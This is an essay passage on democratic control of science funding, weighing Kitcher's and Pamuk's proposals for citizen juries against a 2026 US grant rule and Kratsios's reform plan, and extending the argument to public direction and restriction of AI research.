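Advisers can also lose their influence if they depend on the people they are supposed to question. The US Human Genome Project spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budget on studying its own ethical, legal and social implications, and Kitcher sat on the working group that set the agenda for those studies. The Nation reports that the project's leaders refused to authorise a critical study of research into genes and behaviour. The group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned, and a reorganisation followed. The historian M. Susan Lindee observed that the programme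 could not consider whether mapping the genome was a scientific priority. The group consisted of scholars rather than ordinary citizens, but a citizen jury could lose its influence in the same way if the agency it examined controlled the jury's budget and agenda.

Elected officials have more power than advisers, but they don't always have a reason to use it well. Kitcher explains how they can neglect a minority even when they respond to voters. If people with a rare disease are scattered across many districts, they are too few in any one to affect an election, so politicians gain little by funding research to help them. A small group has a better chance if it is organised, because it can lobby and campaign.

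Politicians also tend to want quick results, and scientists sometimes encourage this. Supporters of the genome project promised Congress medical breakthroughs, although most of the scientists were more interested in basic biology and expected medical benefits to take a long time. Kitcher argues that the promise of cures created pressure for quick results and distracted people from more immediate problems, such as genetic discrimination.

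A citizen jury avoids some of these problems. Its members do not need to win an election, and if organisers choose them at random, lobbyists cannot know in advance whom to approach. But the people who brief the jurors could still sway them, so it matters who does the briefing and what the jurors may do afterwards.

Richardson writes in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society* that Kitcher's 2011 book proposes citizen juries that would mostly carry information between scientists and the public. Scientists would take a representative group of citizens behind the scenes and teach them about the research. The jurors would then explain it to their communities and report back on the reaction. Kitcher adds that the juries might arbitrate some difficult questions. Richardson thinks this gives citizens too little power. He says Kitcher seems unwilling to trust them to define public goals,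 and argues that representative bodies must be able to decide important matters.

Pamuk had already given jurors a larger role in her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017). It proposes science courts where opposing sides argue before a citizen jury while the public watches. She designed the courts for situations where some participants know much more than others. Hearing both sides should make jurors less dependent on any single expert.

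In her 2026 essay, Pamuk suggests citizen oversight juries that would examine decisions about science. This seems a suitable task for a small group of citizens. They could not compare thousands of grant proposals, but they could ask an agency why it funds so little research on adapting to drought, and publish its answer.

### The 2026 dispute over who represents the public

The White House budget office's proposed rule would let officials check grant proposals against the administration's priorities. Bagenstos, who opposes the rule, says it would also make peer review purely advisory and put political appointees in charge of awards. The rule would also let the government end a grant at any time if the research no longer matched the administration's priorities.

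The case for presidential control rests on accountability. In Bagenstos's summary of the Supreme Court's reasoning, the president is the only official the whole country elects, and voters can hold him responsible for the executive branch only if he controls it. This argument has some force against a system run by peer reviewers, whom voters cannot remove.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, makes a different case for reform in *A New Golden Age*. He argues that scientific productivity has slowed even though research spending has grown. Researchers spend nearly half their working hours on administration, and some grants take almost two years to arrive. He believes "too much of our research enterprise has come to serve itself" rather than its scientists.

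Kratsios wants to give reviewers "golden tickets", which would let one person champion an ambitious proposal that a panel might reject. He also recommends faster grants, prizes, and units within agencies to run controlled experiments on funding methods. He wants the government to set clear scientific goals and support a wider range of research organisations. Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined, and he thinks federal funding should adjust to this. According to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026), federal research agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the recommendations.

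Some of these ideas resemble Pamuk's own, since she too wants funders to support unconventional work and check what their money achieves. But in "How to Save Science", she denies that the plan would make science more democratic, though a government that openly chooses national goals might seem more democratic than one that leaves the choice to scientists. She argues that the plan's heavy reliance on AI, commercial incentives and shift of funding to the private sector would further erode the public interest that publicly funded science should serve.

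Her objection to the private sector's role is easier to defend than her objection to AI, because companies choose research partly for profit and citizens cannot vote out their managers. The objection to AI needs more argument, since a tool that speeds up research could also serve an agenda that citizens had chosen.

Kratsios's account of his work supports her conclusion. He describes consulting entrepreneurs, university researchers and venture capitalists. He judges success by whether researchers will feel free in ten years to pursue vital questions they cannot pursue now. He gives ordinary citizens no comparable role. By contrast, Kilgore's original plan, as The Nation describes it, gave labour, agriculture, consumers and industry one board seat each, alongside two scientists.

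Kratsios also wants selection to rest "purely on merit, not the political fashions of the day". That is hard to reconcile with a rule that would let appointees overrule reviewers on merit and cancel grants when priorities change. A ten-year study would run through at least two presidential elections, each of which could change those priorities.

Pamuk charges that these appointees are unaccountable. Defenders of the rule could reply that the appointees answer to a president who answers to voters. But few people choose a president for his views on research into vaccine hesitancy, and Bagenstos points out that a vote for a president does not show agreement with him except perhaps on the most prominent issues.

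Bagenstos thinks Congress has a stronger claim to speak for the public, because laws passed over many years, including those requiring peer review, have more democratic authority than one president's decision at a particular moment. This is a good answer to the claim that only the president can represent the public.

His answer works best for broad priorities, which Congress votes on. Legislators can miss gaps within a field and overlook the scattered minorities that concern Kitcher. Citizen oversight juries could help with both. Nobody elects the jurors, so letting them overrule Congress would be hard to justify, but they could draw its attention to research that nobody is funding.

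## What the argument implies for who directs AI research

Pamuk wrote in 2022 that governments fund most basic research. But companies fund most of the work on the most capable AI systems, so much of her case does not obviously apply to that work.

Pamuk does not discuss AI in her 2018 article, but she does discuss private research funding. She notes that corporations, philanthropists and foundations have paid for a growing share of research since the start of the century. She accepts that this may speed up science, but worries that these funders can put their own idea of a good society into practice without winning a majority for it. She suggests that if private money favours research that benefits particular groups or industries, governments may need to direct public money to counterbalance it.

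There is a great deal to counterbalance in AI, since companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. These companies don't need a majority's approval to decide what those models should be able to do.

### What Pamuk has said about AI

Pamuk's most detailed work on AI concerns how governments use it. Her main example is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. As Pamuk recounts in *Beyond Transparency*, the press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the government did not explain how it was using the tool.

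Pamuk argues that publishing the technical details of such a system would do little for ordinary citizens, who could not interpret them. Officials often don't understand the systems either. Both would depend on experts who have their own interests and do not answer to the public, and who often come from the companies that built the tools. She wants officials instead to explain what a system is for, which mistakes it is designed to avoid and who gains or loses from it.

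Pamuk's best evidence that such explanations can work comes from Britain. After the pandemic forced the government to cancel school-leaving exams, it used an algorithm to predict students' grades. Almost 40 per cent of the grades were lower than students had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Once the government had explained the choices behind the system, people could see who was responsible. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Pamuk acknowledges that the algorithm did not use machine learning, and the public got its explanation only after the damage. She adds that full democratic control would also involve the public while a system is being designed. That comes closer to directing research, but designing a tool for one government department is very different from deciding what AI laboratories should investigate.

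This work on government also suggests a reason for Pamuk's 2026 objection to how heavily Kratsios's plan relies on AI. Scientists who depend on a company's model may end up depending on its experts too, as officials do. But Pamuk has also written that people may sometimes be better off letting a machine make a decision, even one that seems to require judgement, if the machine makes fewer or less harmful mistakes.

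### Restricting research before the harm is certain

Pamuk's argument about dangerous research bears most directly on AI laboratories. In *Risk and Fear*, Pamuk (2021) considers calls to halt research on autonomous weapons, which can attack people without further human intervention, and on geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate. Such calls usually rest on a slippery-slope argument that research on a technology will lead to its use, that its use would be wrong, and that nobody should therefore do the research.

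The claim that research will lead to use is the weak point, since usually nobody can prove or disprove it. Callies (2019) takes the worry seriously in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* but concludes that it should not lead scientists to abandon research on one form of geoengineering. Pamuk accepts that the uncertainty will remain and asks whether a society may restrict the research anyway.

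Pamuk starts from the ethics of research on human subjects. Under the usual rules, an independent committee must approve a study before it begins, the risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and participants must give informed consent. The committee can stop a drug trial without proving that the drug would hurt anyone.

The rules that protect research participants need changing before they can cover a new technology. The harm may come years later, from someone who had no part in the research, and may affect millions of people who cannot each sign a consent form. Pamuk argues that a society may still restrict research to prevent harm from later use, because she sees no moral reason to protect only the participants. She told Undark that citizens or their authorised representatives should decide after public debate, in place of individual consent. She did not think it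 was enough to trust scientists to restrain themselves.

If critics object that governments could allow the research and ban the use, Pamuk could reply that a ban is harder to achieve once a technology exists. By 2022 more than a dozen countries were developing advanced autonomous weapons, and armies were already using some, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2022). The United Nations had been discussing a treaty to ban them since 2014, but only 30 countries had declared support. This history supports Pamuk's case for acting early, but it also suggests that one country could not have prevented the weapons by stopping its own research.

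Pamuk also argues that a society may restrict research because the public is afraid of it, before there is enough evidence that it is dangerous. The comparison with human subjects partly supports this. A person can refuse to join a trial for any reason, including a mistaken one, and researchers still need her consent even if they prove her wrong. But her refusal affects only her own participation, whereas a ban also applies to people who want the research to continue.

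Those people may be the ones with the most at stake. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Pamuk describes how AIDS activists in the 1980s demanded more say over how much risk and uncertainty patients should accept in drug trials. Many of them wanted drugs sooner than the usual standards of proof allowed. If frightened outsiders had been able to halt the trials, patients would have suffered.

A ban based on fear can also prevent researchers from finding out whether the fear is justified. A temporary pause that still allowed research on the danger would avoid much of this problem. Pamuk leaves room for the public to accept risks, telling Undark that people might strongly support some risky research because they expect it to bring a better world. But she mentioned "killer robots" as a possible case with no conceivable benefits.

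### Which of her reasons apply to private laboratories

Pamuk has not worked out how her theory of science funding applies to companies such as OpenAI, so readers have to infer this from her premises. The taxpayer's claim does not apply to these companies, because investors and customers pay for their research. It still applies when governments fund AI research, as many do for weapons.

Pamuk's point about agenda setting partly applies to AI companies. If they concentrate on systems that replace workers and neglect systems that help workers do their jobs, the helpful systems may barely exist by the time legislators debate unemployment. But many private decisions limit what politicians can do later, and a company doesn't take taxpayers' money by choosing one harmless product over another. The risk of losing options is a good reason for governments to fund the neglected systems, but a much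 weaker reason for them to tell companies what to study.

Pamuk also values science as a source of knowledge that citizens can use to check their government. With AI they need a check on companies as well, and the companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems. In *Beyond Transparency* she describes an algorithm that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and invited outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the system was biased against black or poor families. She uses the case to show that openness doesn't guarantee accountability, because the dispute stayed among experts. But without that openness, outsiders would have had little evidence to assess. Her view of science as a check on power therefore supports paying independent researchers to study AI and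 requiring companies to give them access.

The claim based on exposure to risk applies best to AI research. If an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, the potential victims have the same claim to be heard whether a company or a government paid for the system. But this claim covers only dangerous research, so it would not give the public a say in whether a company works on translation or video games.

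### Dividing a public budget for AI research

Suppose Congress sets aside $1 billion for AI research. Pamuk's proposals suggest that different people should make the decisions at each level.

| Decision | Possible division | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Between fields | $400 million for medicine, $300 million for climate forecasting, $300 million for AI safety | Congress, after consulting the public and taking scientists' advice on where progress is likely |
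| Between approaches to safety | $120 million for testing models for dangerous abilities, $90 million for studying how models work internally, $60 million for effects on users and workers, $30 million for unconventional ideas | A committee of scientists with rival views, experts from other disciplines and some non-experts, under rules that Congress sets |
| Between testing projects | 60 grants of $2 million each | Scientists, with a lottery for some of the grants |

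How the money was divided between approaches to safety would attract the least attention, but it could matter a great deal later. If the whole $300 million went on testing, officials might learn that a model was dangerous without knowing how to make it safer, and could then only allow it or ban it. Research on how models work might give them a way to repair it. Most voters couldn't judge the technical prospects of either approach, but they could say whether they wanted officials to have the option of repair.

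Suppose 200 teams apply for the testing grants. Reviewers reject 80 proposals as unsound and fund the 40 they consider best. A lottery then distributes the last 20 grants among the 80 sound proposals that remain, so each has a one-in-four chance.

One of the 40 best proposals might test a model's safeguards by training it to design deadlier viruses. Reviewers could think the science excellent while people outside the laboratory thought the risk unacceptable. Under Pamuk's proposed right to withdraw funding, elected representatives could refuse to pay for the experiment. But refusing public funds would not stop a company from running the same experiment with its own money.

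Public money is unlikely to match private spending on AI, so it would probably do more good on questions that companies have little reason to study, such as the effects of their products on people who never chose to use them.

### Restricting companies and consulting the public

A government would need a law or a court order to stop a dangerous private experiment. On Pamuk's view, widespread fear of AI could be a reason for such restrictions even before the evidence is complete. But people who tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast have not said which research they would stop, or which benefits they would give up. Kitcher would want them to learn more about both before anyone acted on their wishes.

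Opponents of a company's research can also go to court. A lawsuit can force the company to answer its critics in public, and a judge normally gives reasons for a ruling. Pamuk found that the US government's decisions on virus research lacked such reasons. But a judge must decide whether the company broke the law, not how much risk the public is willing to accept, which Pamuk would leave to citizens or their representatives.

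Companies can also ask the public how their models should behave. OpenAI has had a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore advises, according to Talking Points Memo's *Hélène Landemore*. A company might ask citizens, for example, whether a chatbot should give medical advice or how it should discuss abortion. Their answers could improve a product that millions of people use, but the company would still set the research agenda, deciding which abilities to develop next and how fast. It may also present the consultation as more democratic than it is. *The Democratization of Science* lists the abuse of democratic ideals among the worries about public participation.

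### The case against public control

Many of the people who understand the most advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them. A public body that tried to direct their research would depend on them for information, and Pamuk's own account of government algorithms shows how easily experts can gain power that way. She could answer that the public therefore needs independent experts, and that knowing how a model works does not entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people should face.

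Public deliberation is also slow, and a model may be out of date before a citizen jury has finished discussing it. Legislators could partly solve this by deciding in advance which test results should trigger a pause, so that not every experiment needs a debate. They would still be slow to respond to unforeseen dangers.

International competition is a more serious problem for restrictions. If the United States alone halted its research, developers in China or elsewhere could use the time to catch up. Pamuk could argue for an international agreement, but the long talks on autonomous weapons are not encouraging. A national ban makes the most sense when an experiment is itself dangerous, because stopping it removes a risk even if other countries continue theirs. Competition is a much weaker objection to public funding for safety research, which need not slow anyone down.

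Company owners can object that they are risking their own money, and researchers can object that they should be free to choose their questions. These are good objections to a government setting a company's whole agenda, but neither group has a right to expose other people to serious danger without their agreement. Governments already restrict private work with explosives and radioactive material for this reason.

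Critics can also cite Pamuk's own fears about political control against her. A government with the power to stop AI research might use it to punish a company that criticised the president, or to demand better surveillance tools. The State Department's search of students' posts makes this concern more than theoretical. Pamuk could reply that she already rejects unaccountable control by presidential appointees, and that a power to stop dangerous experiments under published rules would be much narrower than a power to direct research. But officials would still have to interpret "dangerous", and they could define it too broadly.

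In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens authority over the algorithms that run large online platforms. The aim is to limit corporate power without giving governments too much of it. Aytac designed the boards for platforms rather than research laboratories, where members would need access to trade secrets and help from people who understood the experiments. Unless that help came from outside both the company and the government, the citizens could depend on the people they were meant to control.
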